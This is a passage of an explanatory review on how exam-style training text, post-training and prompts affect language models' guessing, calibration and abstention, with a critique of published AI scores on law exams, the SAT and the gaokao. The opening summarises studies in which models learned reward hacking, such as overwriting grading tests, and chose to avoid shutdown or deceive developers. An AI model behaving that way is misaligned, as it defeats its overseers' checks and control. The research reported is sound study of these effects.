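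Ordinary post-training removed most of this effect, including nearly all of the increase in the worst behaviours, such as overwriting the tests that grade a program. Small differences remained in milder behaviours. But the documents may have a delayed effect. In another experiment, the researchers first trained models to be helpful, which made them seek reward very little, and then put them in an environment that rewarded hacking. The models that had earlier trained on documents about reward hacking became substantially more reward-seeking than the others.

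Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these experiments in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the text about AI systems. Each test question described an invented situation and asked the model to choose between two actions, one of which was misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving the developers. For some questions, the researchers had generated training documents about AI systems in similar situations. The table shows how often base models chose the misaligned action.

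| Training data | Questions with related documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up about 1% of the training text. After the same post-training, and when instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about aligned AI. The effect of documents about misaligned AI did not last. After post-training, the model trained on them chose the misaligned action less often than the model trained on ordinary text.

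### How closely exam advice resembles these documents

Coaches give the same exam tips in many different words, which was the condition that mattered most in the chatbot experiment. But exam advice is about students, while the documents in the three experiments were about a named chatbot, Claude or AI systems, and the tests put the model in the role they described. To act on exam advice, a model would have to treat a question as part of an exam and answer as a candidate would.

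A lettered question under the heading "Section A" could easily have that effect, especially on a base model, which predicts the rest of the exam page. A casual question about someone's birthday looks much less like an exam. Test-taking advice therefore more plausibly explains why models habitually pick an option than why they invent facts in conversation.

The documents about reward hacking are closest in content to exam advice, because test-wiseness also means gaining marks without the knowledge the test is meant to measure. The documents from Tice and colleagues describe an AI choosing one action and explain why it rejected the other, so they are more like worked explanations than tips.

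The amounts of text are harder to compare. If advice on exam tactics made up only 0.01% of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens, it would come to about 590 million tokens. Hu and colleagues made three training passes over 150 million tokens of documents about reward hacking, but they trained on these documents alone, while exam advice is scattered among other pages. Concentration makes a difference. In experiments by Tice's team, 500 million tokens added at the very end of base training had nearly as large an effect after post-training as about ten times as many spread throughout.

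Recalling a tactic also doesn't prove that a model uses it. DeepSeek-V3 cited exam tactics when it reasoned about the invented gland, but its score hardly changed. This fits Berglund and colleagues' finding that models recall descriptions more easily than they act on them.

### Calibration before and after post-training

The best-known evidence against exam text as the cause comes from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which found that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and lost much of that calibration in post-training. A well-calibrated model's confidence matches its accuracy, so the answers it gives a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites the report as evidence that post-training can harm calibration even while accuracy improves. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but later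 studies of other models have found a similar pattern.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that nearly all the base models it tested were well calibrated when they answered directly, including some with a billion parameters or fewer. Among three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the base version and the one with only instruction tuning were better calibrated than the one that had also gone through preference training, which was significantly miscalibrated.

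The loss used in each stage suggests why. Suppose that B is the right answer to 70% of the questions that look alike to a model. If the model gives B a probability q each time, its average loss is

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The average loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the model gives B a probability of 0.7. At a probability of 0.95, the loss rises to 0.93. Training on answer keys by next-token prediction therefore penalises overconfidence. Instruction tuning usually uses the same kind of loss, but preference training doesn't, so it can make a model favour an answer far more strongly than the answer's chance of being right justifies.

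This makes exam text an unlikely source of overconfidence, at least when a model has learned the text well. It is weaker evidence that exam text doesn't cause guessing. A model that gives each of four letters a probability of 25% may be calibrated, but it still produces a letter when asked for an answer. An answer key with no blanks can teach a model to guess like this without making it overconfident.

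Base models are not always well calibrated. In the 2025 study, they became miscalibrated when they reasoned step by step, and they were underconfident on mathematics. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) used five Qwen3 base models to estimate how likely the answers of their post-trained versions were to be right. These estimates were worse than those based on how often the post-trained model gave the same answer.

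Some of these habits may come from the conversational format. In *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to the wording of a question than the base version. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own reply than when the user supplies it. The model and the answer are the same in both cases, so the model's general training can't explain the difference unless the format also has an effect.

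### Abstention before and after post-training

Direct comparisons of base and post-trained models give less consistent results. Góral and colleagues found that base models often did better when no option was right, both in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and in the mathematics models described earlier. On sums with two wrong options and no hint, the 14-billion-parameter base model succeeded 80% of the time and the post-trained version 39%. For the 7-billion-parameter models, the rates were 41% and 0%. However, the larger base model did not have this advantage on MMLU questions.

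The researchers suggest that human raters may pass on their own habit of choosing an option. They estimate that about 40% of the examples they checked in a popular preference dataset contain errors. If they are right, schooling could influence even models trained without exam text, through the people who rate the models' answers.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of questions that a model should not answer outright. One example is how much medicine to give a dog whose weight is not stated. Others rest on false premises or have no known answer. The team compared a Llama 3.1 base model with versions saved after each stage of post-training. Overall, post-training made the model more likely to abstain when it should, except on questions whose context lacked necessary details. But the final stage, reinforcement learning with answers a program could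 check, made it less likely to abstain.

The two studies define success differently. A model can pass the sums test just by writing the right total. To pass the abstention test, it must express doubt or explain why it can't answer, which assistants learn to do in post-training. Both results are consistent with post-training either strengthening or weakening the habit.

Reasoning models are more informative, because researchers can compare them with models that share their pretraining. Kirichenko's team compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they came from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, and they also abstained less on the mathematics and science questions that reasoning training is meant to help with. Allowing more tokens for reasoning generally made abstention worse. Some models expressed uncertainty while reasoning but then gave a definite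 answer.

Exam text in pretraining can't explain this decline, because both models in each pair had the same pretraining. The decline fits the idea that training on questions with one right answer discourages abstention, as does the earlier finding that reasoning models gain most from seeing the options. But much of the material for reasoning training consists of exam-style problems, so test-preparation text may still contribute at this later stage.

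Post-training can also teach a model to abstain more. *DeclineCraft* (2026) examined three small models fine-tuned to do this. All three declined more of the unanswerable questions than the models they came from, but they also answered fewer of the answerable ones. In one model, accuracy on answerable questions fell from 49.1% to 22.7%. The fine-tuning mostly made the models answer less often, without making them better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

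### When blanks are free

If the prompt or scoring rule fully explained the guessing, models would stop once told that wrong answers lose marks and blanks do not. *Check The Scoreboard* tested this by deducting 1/(n − 1) for a wrong answer to a question with n options. The strong GPT-5 models rarely abstained, while the weaker Command R+ often did.

This is poor evidence of a guessing habit in GPT-5. With four options, a wrong answer loses one third of a mark, so answering raises the expected score whenever the model's confidence in its answer is above 25%. A model that can rule out even one option should answer, and Command R+ probably lost marks by abstaining.

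Larger penalties make a better test. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) stated penalties from 0 to 100 in the prompt. If a right answer earns one mark, a model facing a penalty of 100 should answer only when it is more than 99% confident. The models mostly kept answering and incurred large losses, even though their stated confidence was a useful guide to whether they were right. They could have done better by abstaining when that confidence was too low.

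Instructions have a larger effect than penalties. When Kim and Jung removed the right option, changing the penalty moved no model's error rate by more than 1.5 percentage points. Explicit permission to reject all the options had a much larger effect. Góral's team also found that wording had a large effect. Llama 3.1 405B rejected two wrong options 42.5% of the time with the original prompt, but 80% on average across six versions of the prompt.

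The lettered layout seems to matter less. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), adding the option "Unknown" to true-or-false logic questions led three models to choose it 34.5% of the time. Their accuracy fell by 19.8 points, so they were often abstaining on questions they could answer. When the researchers relabelled the choices as A, B and C, most models abstained about as often. If the look of an exam question triggered a habit of always answering, the relabelling should have reduced abstention.

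Adding "Unknown" as an option to ordinary multiple-choice questions in science and medicine had little effect. The models already answered between 83% and 99% of those questions correctly, so there was little reason to choose it, and the result does not necessarily reflect an exam habit.

Models also respond very differently to the same permission to answer "none", which the prompt can't explain. Eltahir and colleagues deleted the right option from reading questions and told 11 models that they could answer "none". Depending on the model, they still chose an option between 12% and 97.5% of the time. Abstention rates varied just as widely on Wilcox and colleagues' Arctic questions. The developers' training choices are a likely reason, though these could include the pretraining data as well as post-training.

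### Adding exam-style text to training

No published experiment appears to have added or removed only test-preparation text and then measured these habits. The closest comes from Nvidia. To create reasoning questions for *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025), the company started with ones from the US law school admission test, China's civil service exam and a collection of algebra problems. It then had other models write similar questions with worked solutions, producing 8.2 billion tokens.

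Nvidia then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on another 100 billion tokens, replacing 5% of the mix with these questions. It compared this model with one trained on the same total amount of text without them.

| Test | Without the questions | With the questions |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (up to ten options) | 44.2% | 56.4% |
| MMLU (four options) | 72.7% | 73.0% |
| Mathematics, average | 37.9% | 39.7% |
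| Commonsense reasoning, average | 71.8% | 71.4% |

Nvidia attributes the 12-point gain on MMLU-Pro to better reasoning, which helps the model choose among many distractors. The gain could also come from practice with questions that have more than four options. The flat MMLU score fits either explanation, since the model's earlier training probably already taught it the four-option format. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because every added question came with worked reasoning. It also didn't measure abstention, calibration or options-only accuracy.

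*Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison, though it tests instruction data, a broader category than exam preparation text. The Chinese video company Bilibili trained a 1.9-billion-parameter model twice from the same checkpoint, and only one run included 7% instruction data in the last part of pretraining. That run scored 51.2% on MMLU, against 43.8% for the other. The 7.4-point gain is close to the 7.3-point lead of newer models over older ones at equal compute.

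On GSM8K, where the model writes its own answers to maths problems, the score rose from 12.8% to 28.9%, so the benefit was not limited to multiple-choice questions. The HellaSwag score fell by more than five points. Instruction data include many tasks besides exam questions, and the report doesn't give the share of each, so the experiment shows the effect of instruction data as a whole.

Bilibili also released a model trained without instruction data and a counterpart trained with it. Anyone could test both on questions that have no right option, or show them only the options with the question hidden. DataDecide, another set of public models, includes versions trained without particular kinds of text. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) used a version trained without one collection of instruction-style tasks to rate how distressed the writers of online posts were. That version rated most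 posts "mild" and almost never used the categories on either side. A version trained without Reddit did the same, so the pattern isn't evidence of an effect specific to instruction-style text.

### Tracing answers to documents

Researchers can also trace a model's answer back to the training text that made it more likely. Influence functions estimate how much the probability of an answer would change if a particular document had more or less weight in training. This avoids retraining the model without each document, but the results are only estimates.

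*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), by Ruis and colleagues, argues that models reason by drawing on documents that show how to carry out a procedure. If so, a worked solution to one problem could help a model solve many others. An explanation of how to factorise x² − 5x − 14, for example, could help it factorise other expressions, with or without multiple-choice options.

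A model might learn a sound method from a page's explanation and, from the same page's answer key, a habit of choosing a letter. Removing all exam text could make a model less likely to guess but also worse at mathematics. A tracing study could check whether the same pages have both effects by comparing the documents that most influence a correct calculation with those that most influence the choice of a wrong option afterwards. GPT-5-mini correctly calculated 1.582 but then answered 1.618. This would be a good case to trace, but OpenAI's training data isn't public, so researchers would need an open model that makes the same mistake.

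### An experiment with four matched models

The missing experiment would train four copies of one model on equal amounts of text. The first copy would get exam questions, answer keys, worked explanations and advice on tactics. The second would get the same material without the advice, the third would get only the advice, and the fourth would get none of this material. The researchers would replace any missing questions and explanations with plain prose covering the same facts and methods, because otherwise the models trained on exam questions might do better just from having learned more about the subject.

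Suppose the researchers then removed the right option from a set of questions and measured how often each model chose a wrong one. These results are invented:

| Training text | Questions | No questions |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | 42% | 22% |
| No advice | 35% | 20% |

Adding questions raises the rate by 20 points when advice is present and by 15 points when it is absent, an average of 17.5. Adding advice raises the rate by 7 points when questions are present and by 2 points when they are absent, an average of 4.5. Results like these would suggest that models learn the habit mainly from examples, and that advice matters more once a model has examples to apply it to.

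The researchers would need to repeat the measurements after post-training. One version would give a mark for a right answer and nothing for anything else, and another would also deduct marks for wrong answers. They would test each model with and without permission to abstain. If exam text were the main cause, the four models would differ from the start and remain different after either kind of post-training. If post-training were the main cause, the models would become similar after post-training with the same scoring rule, but the two rules would produce different rates of guessing. If the prompt were the main cause, permission to abstain would remove most of the errors in every version.

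The model trained on neither kind of text might not know how to answer with a letter. Tice's team solved this problem by giving every model a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions, but here that would add the material under study. It would be safer to train the models briefly on questions that need no outside knowledge, such as matching a stated colour to its letter, and to include some questions with no right option. The researchers could also let the models write their own answers instead of choosing a letter.

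The experiment need not take a prohibitive amount of computing. Pretraining one of Tice's models took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, but *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a method that takes less computing, in which a finished model is trained briefly on different mixes of data. Its 19 short runs took less computing than three runs of 50 billion tokens, so they averaged under 8 billion tokens each. At that rate, training each of the four models three times, to check for chance variation, would take less than 100 billion tokens. That is no more than the midtraining of a single Olmo 3 model takes, and Ettinger and colleagues have published the data for that stage.

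Short runs have two drawbacks. The starting model would already have learned from exam pages in its pretraining data, so even the copy given no added exam text would have seen some. Exam text concentrated at the end of training could also have a larger effect than the same text scattered through a web crawl. Only pretraining from scratch on a filtered corpus would avoid both problems, and the filtering would need an exam-text classifier accurate enough not to remove large amounts of ordinary educational writing.

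## Published scores on the bar exam, SAT, gaokao and CET

Nobody appears to have run that experiment, so most public claims about AI and exams rest on published scores. Some overstate how well the model did, perhaps because the questions were in its training data or the markers were lenient. Other scores are sound, but the comparison with people is misleading, often because the people tested were weaker than typical candidates.

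### GPT-4's bar exam score

In March 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) describes the test behind this claim. An early version of GPT-4 took the Uniform Bar Examination. The 200 multiple-choice questions came from an official practice exam made up of past questions, and the six essay questions and two practical tasks came from the July 2022 exam.

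GPT-4 answered 75.7% of the bar exam's multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 49.2% for ChatGPT and about 68% for recent human candidates. It did best in contract law, where it scored 88% and people scored 70%. It did worse than people in constitutional law and in torts, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence.

The prompts asked GPT-4 to rank its top three options, which gives some idea of how well it could eliminate wrong answers. On average across the seven subjects, it ranked the right answer first 76% of the time and second or third 21% of the time, and left it out 3% of the time. If it had ranked the other options at random whenever its first choice was wrong, it would have left out the right answer about 8% of the time. GPT-4 therefore had partial knowledge of many questions it missed. The exception was Torts, where it left out the right answer about 15% of the time,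 more often than random ranking would.

Two of the researchers, a law professor and a practising lawyer, marked the written answers together and gave both the essays and the practical tasks an average of 4.2 out of 6.

| Part of the exam | Maximum | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 200 | 157 | 116 |
| Essays | 120 | 84 | 60 |
| Practical tasks | 80 | 56 | 37 |
| Total | 400 | 297 | 213 |

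States that use this exam set the pass mark between 260 and 273, so GPT-4 passed everywhere.

GPT-4's multiple-choice score on the bar exam has held up well. OpenAI checked its training data for the questions and reported finding none, although such a check could miss reworded copies. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, repeated this part of the exam 50 times and got an average of 75.6%.

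He also found that GPT-4's score depended on the prompt. It scored 70.9% when the prompt only told it to answer the question, and 79.5% when the prompt mentioned the bar exam and included sample questions with worked explanations. Among people taking the exam for the first time, these scores are at the 64th and 87th percentiles. The few pages of test-preparation text in the second prompt may have helped considerably, but the two prompts also differed in formatting and instructions.

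The written score is less reliable. Katz and colleagues gave GPT-4 one part of each essay question at a time because they found that this produced more detailed answers, whereas candidates see all the parts together. Martínez points out that the markers had no official marking guide, had no training as bar examiners, and knew they were marking a model's work. The markers compared its answers with good answers published by a state bar, but the marks those answers had received are unknown. Real examiners first mark 30 practice essays to agree on a standard.

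Katz and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reproduce official marking. They tried to mark conservatively, and peers who assessed samples of the answers gave marks at least as high. GPT-4 also scored far enough above the pass mark that moderate marking errors would not have made it fail.

### The 90th percentile

The larger problem with OpenAI's claim is its comparison group. The exam's writers do not publish percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source for its figure. Martínez found a possible source in an early draft by Katz and colleagues, which mentioned a percentile chart from a recent sitting. Illinois used to publish such charts for its own, similar exam. In its February 2019 chart, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile.

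Most people who take the bar exam in February have already failed it. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating it. The national average on the multiple-choice part was 131.2 in February 2026, according to ABA Journal's *Repeat test takers drag down bar pass rates for February exam* (2026). Martínez uses an average of 143.8 for first-time takers.

He estimated GPT-4's percentile against four groups, using the score of 298 that OpenAI reported.

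| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written part |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows assume that scores follow a bell curve. First-time candidates' total scores average 287.6, and Martínez's conversion table implies a standard deviation of about 35. A score of 298 is then 0.3 standard deviations above the average, higher than about 62% of first-time candidates. About 31% of them score below 270, the most common pass mark. Among the remaining candidates, 298 is at the 45th percentile, calculated as (62 − 31)/(100 − 31). The article's abstract gives the 48th percentile, which its conversion table lists for a score of 300.

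These are estimates, and the Illinois charts date from before the state adopted the national exam. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that Katz and colleagues rejected Martínez's conclusion. Still, the February group does not represent the typical candidate well. A high percentile also means less on the bar exam than on an admissions test, because candidates gain little from scoring above the pass mark.

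Compared with every group of test takers, GPT-4 ranked much higher on multiple choice than on the written part. This may be because seeing the answer options helps models more than it helps people. It could also be because GPT-4 was worse at legal writing than at recalling the law. The size of the gap is in doubt because the marking was uncertain.

### Newer models on law exams

Recent models make few mistakes on the bar exam's multiple-choice questions. In Descrybe's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini* (2026), ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each got between 13 and 23 of 200 questions wrong. GPT-4 would have missed about 49 at its 2023 rate, and the average candidate about 64. Descrybe published the results to launch a rival product, so it had no reason to overstate these models' scores. But official practice questions have been on sale for years, and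 newer models have had more chances to train on copies of them.

Written exams give more varied results. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) covers three essay questions from the Thai bar exam. Eight models averaged 13.1 out of 30, while 42 students averaged 12.0. Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 20, one mark below the best student, but five of the eight models did no better than the median student.

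The models did worst on a question about a partnership, which required them to separate the partners' duties to one another from their liability to outsiders. Three of the eight models scored zero or one on it. On the other two questions, which required more mechanical use of legal rules, they did at least as well as the students on average.

*TW-LegalBench* (2026) reports that five models reached the standard for admission to the bar in Taiwan. GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and a Qwen3 model came close to the average of successful candidates. None reached the standard for judges and prosecutors, whose exam has the same questions but weights the subjects differently. The human scores came from the real exam, but two AI models marked the AI answers, so the comparison depends on whether those models mark as strictly as the examiners.

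Experts gave the models' answers an average of only 25.6 out of 100 in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026). The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and o3, which their developers have since replaced. Giving Claude 3 Opus the relevant statutes raised its score from 30.4 to 37.1, so gaps in its knowledge of Japanese law explain only part of its low score.

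The closest comparison with students comes from law school finals, not a bar exam. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI’s Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026) reports that University of Maryland professors graded GPT-5.5 on the same curve as their students. Its grades ranged from A+ to B+, compared with A+ to B for o3 a year earlier, but it did worse than o3 on some measures. The professors suggest that progress on legal tests may be levelling off, but a handful of exams with different questions each year aren't enough to establish this.

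Exam scores partly predict how well models do other legal work. *LegalScope* (2026) tested 28 groups of models on public law exams and on questions from real Chinese cases. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.82, so exam scores account for about two thirds of the variation in case scores. Some models with middling exam scores did well on the case questions, while some with the highest exam scores no longer ranked at the top.

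### The SAT

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 also includes the best-known AI scores on the SAT. GPT-4 scored 710 out of 800 in reading and writing, at about the 93rd percentile, and 700 in mathematics, at about the 89th. The older GPT-3.5 scored 670 and 590. OpenAI tested the models on recent official papers or practice exams from commercial study guides.

Comparing GPT-4 with human candidates is sounder for the SAT than for the bar exam, because College Board publishes percentiles for SAT scores and OpenAI explained how it converted the model's results. It is less clear what GPT-4's score measures, because the prompt for each multiple-choice section included questions from a similar exam with sample explanations and answers. This gave GPT-4 practice with the format just before the test, though human candidates usually practise too.

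OpenAI also compared GPT-4 before and after post-training on the multiple-choice parts of its exam collection. The base model averaged 73.7% and the post-trained model 74.0%. GPT-4 therefore had nearly all of the ability behind these scores, whether knowledge, exam technique or both, before post-training. Post-training did make its calibration worse.

In 2024, College Board moved students in the United States to a digital SAT, in which the difficulty of the second half of each section depends on how well the student did in the first half. GPT-4's scores come from the older paper format, so they are not directly comparable with current students' scores.

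Developers now more often report harder tests such as GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, which have no percentiles because no national population takes them. There is therefore little evidence of how current models perform on the SAT. These models' results on gaokao mathematics suggest that they would do very well on the SAT's mathematics section, but this is an inference from a different exam.

### Early gaokao scores

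For *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models on GAOKAO Benchmark* (2023), Zhang, Li and colleagues assembled GAOKAO-Bench, a collection of 2,811 questions from the national papers of 2010 to 2022. A program marked the 1,781 questions with fixed answers. Two teachers marked each answer to the remaining questions, and the team averaged their marks.

The researchers calculated the share of marks that a model earned on each type of question in each subject, then weighted the shares as in the real exam to get a total out of 750. The better of two GPT-4 versions got 447 in the science stream and 485 in the humanities stream. ChatGPT got 300 and 368. These totals come from 13 years of questions, so they are not marks on any one exam paper, and the study has no group of human candidates for comparison.

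The questions had been online for years, so models could have memorised some of them. The team checked this with fixed-answer questions from 2023. Accuracy fell by 0.6 points for one version of GPT-4 and 2.4 for the other, which the researchers consider normal variation in difficulty. It fell by about six points for two smaller Chinese models, ChatGLM and ChatGLM2. This suggests that contamination added little to GPT-4's score on this type of question, but the result is less clear for the smaller models.

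The choice of marker made a larger difference. When GPT-4 Turbo replaced the teachers as marker of the written answers, the better GPT-4 version's humanities total rose from 485 to 535 and its science total fell from 447 to 440. This is a reason for caution about other results that depend on AI markers, such as those from Taiwan, particularly in subjects where answers are hard to mark objectively.

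### A model trained on 17.5 million exam questions

Lei, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *GAOKAO-Eval*, avoided the problem of old questions by using the June 2024 gaokao papers. The open models they tested were all released before the exam, and they added GPT-4o for comparison. They recruited 54 teachers with experience of marking the gaokao and did not tell them that the answers came from AI. At least three teachers marked each written answer.

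The researchers also built a model called WQX to find out what large-scale exam training could do. They started from a 20-billion-parameter InternLM base model and collected more than 25 million exam questions from websites and books, of which 17.5 million remained after they removed duplicates. They added more than a gigabyte of text from academic books.

To improve this material, the team used another InternLM model to fill in missing steps in worked solutions and write explanations for questions that it could answer reliably. They checked its reliability on multiple-choice questions by varying the order of the answers. They also used the questions to search Common Crawl for related pages, and kept only pages that helped the model answer something it had previously got wrong. They then trained WQX on the full collection twice.

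On the 2024 papers, WQX did about as well as GPT-4o. The table lists the three highest totals and the lowest, out of 750, on the new-curriculum papers.

| Model | Science stream | Humanities stream |
|---|---|---|
| WQX | 468.5 | 531.5 |
| GPT-4o | 467 | 531 |
| Qwen2-72B, text only | 465 | 546 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 321 | 363 |

WQX's result is strong evidence that a relatively small model trained heavily on exam material can do well on new exams. It is weaker evidence about exam habits, because the training taught subject knowledge, problem-solving methods and the exam format together. The researchers report that WQX also scored higher than its base model on general tests such as MMLU, which could reflect either better knowledge or better exam technique.

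WQX also scored 84.9% on the older GAOKAO-Bench questions. That figure is less trustworthy because a collection of 17.5 million questions from websites and books could easily include past gaokao papers.

The next table compares the share of marks that each model earned on multiple-choice questions with its share on all other questions. The shares combine the published marks for mathematics, the three sciences, history, geography and politics on the same papers. Mixtral's figures leave out geography.

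| Model | Multiple choice | All other questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% | 44% |
| WQX | 70% | 47% |
| Qwen2-72B | 65% | 48% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 32% | 35% |

The first three models did much better on multiple-choice questions than on written ones. Some of the difference must come from guessing, and some from the written questions being harder, since they often need several steps. Many questions also came with pictures, which some of the models could not process. Mixtral did slightly better without options, and in history it earned 42 of the 52 marks for written answers but only 12 of the 48 for multiple choice. Models therefore do not always do better on multiple choice, even when they can write good answers.

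Despite WQX's heavy exam training, its advantage on multiple choice was slightly smaller than GPT-4o's. If that training had mainly taught it to exploit the answer options, its advantage should have been larger. However, the two models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of exam training.

### Hard and easy questions

Lei and colleagues doubt that high gaokao scores show strong ability, mainly because the models' marks hardly depended on how difficult a question was. People usually do well on easy questions and badly on hard ones. The Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, describes this pattern as

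P = e^(θ − b)/(1 + e^(θ − b))

where P is the probability of a right answer, θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. It rises to 88% for a question two units easier and falls to 12% for one two units harder.

The language models' scores did not follow this curve. Its R² was about −0.2, which means that it predicted the scores less accurately than assuming the average score for every question. The models also scored very differently on questions of similar difficulty.

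This suggests that a total score is a poor guide to which questions a model will get right. A model that scores 90% may fail easy questions that a student with the same score would almost certainly get right. However, the finding depends on difficulty ratings that came from expert judgements combined with AI comparisons of pairs of questions, not from candidates' results. The Rasch equation also fixes how steeply scores should fall as difficulty rises, so the fit could be poor because the ratings use a different scale. Fitting the same curve to real candidates' answers would show how much of the poor fit is specific to AI.

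Questions that are hard for people may also not be hard for models. When the researchers measured difficulty by the number of tokens OpenAI's o1 used for reasoning, R² rose to 0.10. The fit is still weak, but the increase supports the idea that the order of difficulty is different for models.

The researchers' other reason for doubt is the quality of the answers. One model reached the right answer to a mathematics problem despite errors in its working. Another made up an ancient poem, and a third copied a whole passage when asked for a short summary. Markers also disagreed about AI answers, especially in politics and history. The researchers counted a mark as inconsistent if it was more than one standard deviation from the average, and for some models the share of inconsistent marks in politics reached 41%. But about 32% of marks would meet this definition if they followed a normal distribution,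 so most of that 41% may be ordinary variation.

These are problems with interpreting the models' scores. The study does not rank the models against real candidates, and its "human" pattern is a theoretical curve.

### The 2026 gaokao

About 12.9 million people registered for the 2026 gaokao, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). When Guangdong province released its results on 24 June, the newspaper Yangcheng Evening News published *广东高考放榜，大模型“高考全科”测评* (2026), a test of eight AI models in all subjects. The newspaper reports that Claude Opus 4.8 and iFlytek's Spark X2 tied for the highest science-stream total, 708, and that Spark was the only model above 700 in the humanities stream. The other six were Gemini 3.5 Flash, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and models from Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu.

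The article does not give the maximum, but the full gaokao is worth 750 marks, so the top score is about 94%. In the 2024 tests by Lei and colleagues, Qwen2-72B had the best science total, scoring 488 (65%) on another set of national papers. The two tests had different papers and markers, but the gap is far too large for those differences to explain fully.

Each model answered once, with its reasoning set to the highest level and no follow-up questions. Two experienced teachers marked the written answers independently, without knowing which model wrote them. Two markers are few for eight models and nine subjects, compared with the 54 teachers who marked the 2024 papers.

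The models' scores have two more serious weaknesses. The newspaper had no official copies of the exam papers, so it compared several versions circulating online and warned that the result might not match the originals exactly. It also used the models' public websites and does not say whether it switched off web search. Answers to the gaokao appear online soon after each exam, so a model with search could have found some of them.

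A score of 708 doesn't reliably show where a model would have placed among Guangdong's candidates. The newspaper notes that it would put a model among the top students whose exact scores the province withholds, but a few marks matter a great deal at the top of the ranking. The newspaper replaced the Guangdong geography paper with one from Shandong, which affects the humanities totals. Guangdong also converts candidates' marks in two of their subjects according to their rank, and the newspaper does not explain whether it converted the models' marks in the same way.

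The best models now seem to lose more marks for style than for wrong answers. The eight essays scored between 53 and 57, and the best one lost a mark for its length. On the last mathematics problem, Spark got 15 of 17 marks and lost the other two for using university notation. An expert interviewed by the newspaper predicted that AI would get full marks in ordinary gaokao mathematics in about a year.

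A week earlier, Zhidongxi's *从高考数学满分到AI辅助填志愿，国产大模型走到哪一步了？* (2026) had also reported full marks, with Tencent's assistant Yuanbao scoring 150 out of 150 on two national mathematics papers and 142 out of 150 in Chinese. The article focuses on Yuanbao and doesn't name the competitors in its comparison, so readers can't check the ranking. Its scores are also based on versions of the papers that people had reconstructed from memory.

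Its account of one multiple-choice question is a good example of an exam tactic in use. The question lists 12 numbers: 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13, 15, 17 and 19. It asks for a way to put them in six pairs so that the sums of the pairs rise in equal steps of d. The options for d are 2, 4, 6 and 8. The numbers add up to 108, so if the smallest sum is u, then

2u + 5d = 36

Yuanbao tried the options. A step of 4 gives u = 8, and Yuanbao found six pairs with sums of 8, 12, 16, 20, 24 and 28. A step of 6 gives u = 3, which is impossible because the two smallest numbers add up to 4. A step of 8 makes u negative.

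Zhidongxi calls this a common exam technique used in place of a full derivation, but here the full derivation is hardly longer. All 12 numbers are odd, so every sum is even and d must be even. Since u is at least 4, d can only be 2 or 4. If d were 2, u would be 13, which is odd, so d is 4. Yuanbao's use of the options is therefore weak evidence that the score overstates its ability.

The article also reports small gaps in Yuanbao's reasoning on two other questions, including a doubtful statement about how many lines meet a condition. Yuanbao lost no marks for these gaps because 73 of the 150 marks depend only on the final answer. A student or a model can therefore get a perfect score with imperfect reasoning.

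Commercial interests are another reason to treat press scores with care. NetEase's *大模型高考放榜* (2026), which presents Spark as the best model at exams, lists four press tests in which Spark came first or near the top. They include the Yangcheng Evening News test and a Beijing News mathematics test in which Spark scored 148. The article then promotes iFlytek's products for schools. Good results from several newspapers are better evidence than one, but a list chosen to favour one company leaves out any tests in which its model did badly. Leading models now score very highly across the press tests, but these tests are much less reliable as evidence of which model is best.

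### The CET

There is very little direct evidence on how language models perform on the CET. No well-known study seems to have tested a current model on a complete paper, with trained examiners marking the writing and translation, and compared its scores with those of real candidates. Claims that a model would pass CET-4 or CET-6 therefore rest mostly on its results in other English tests.

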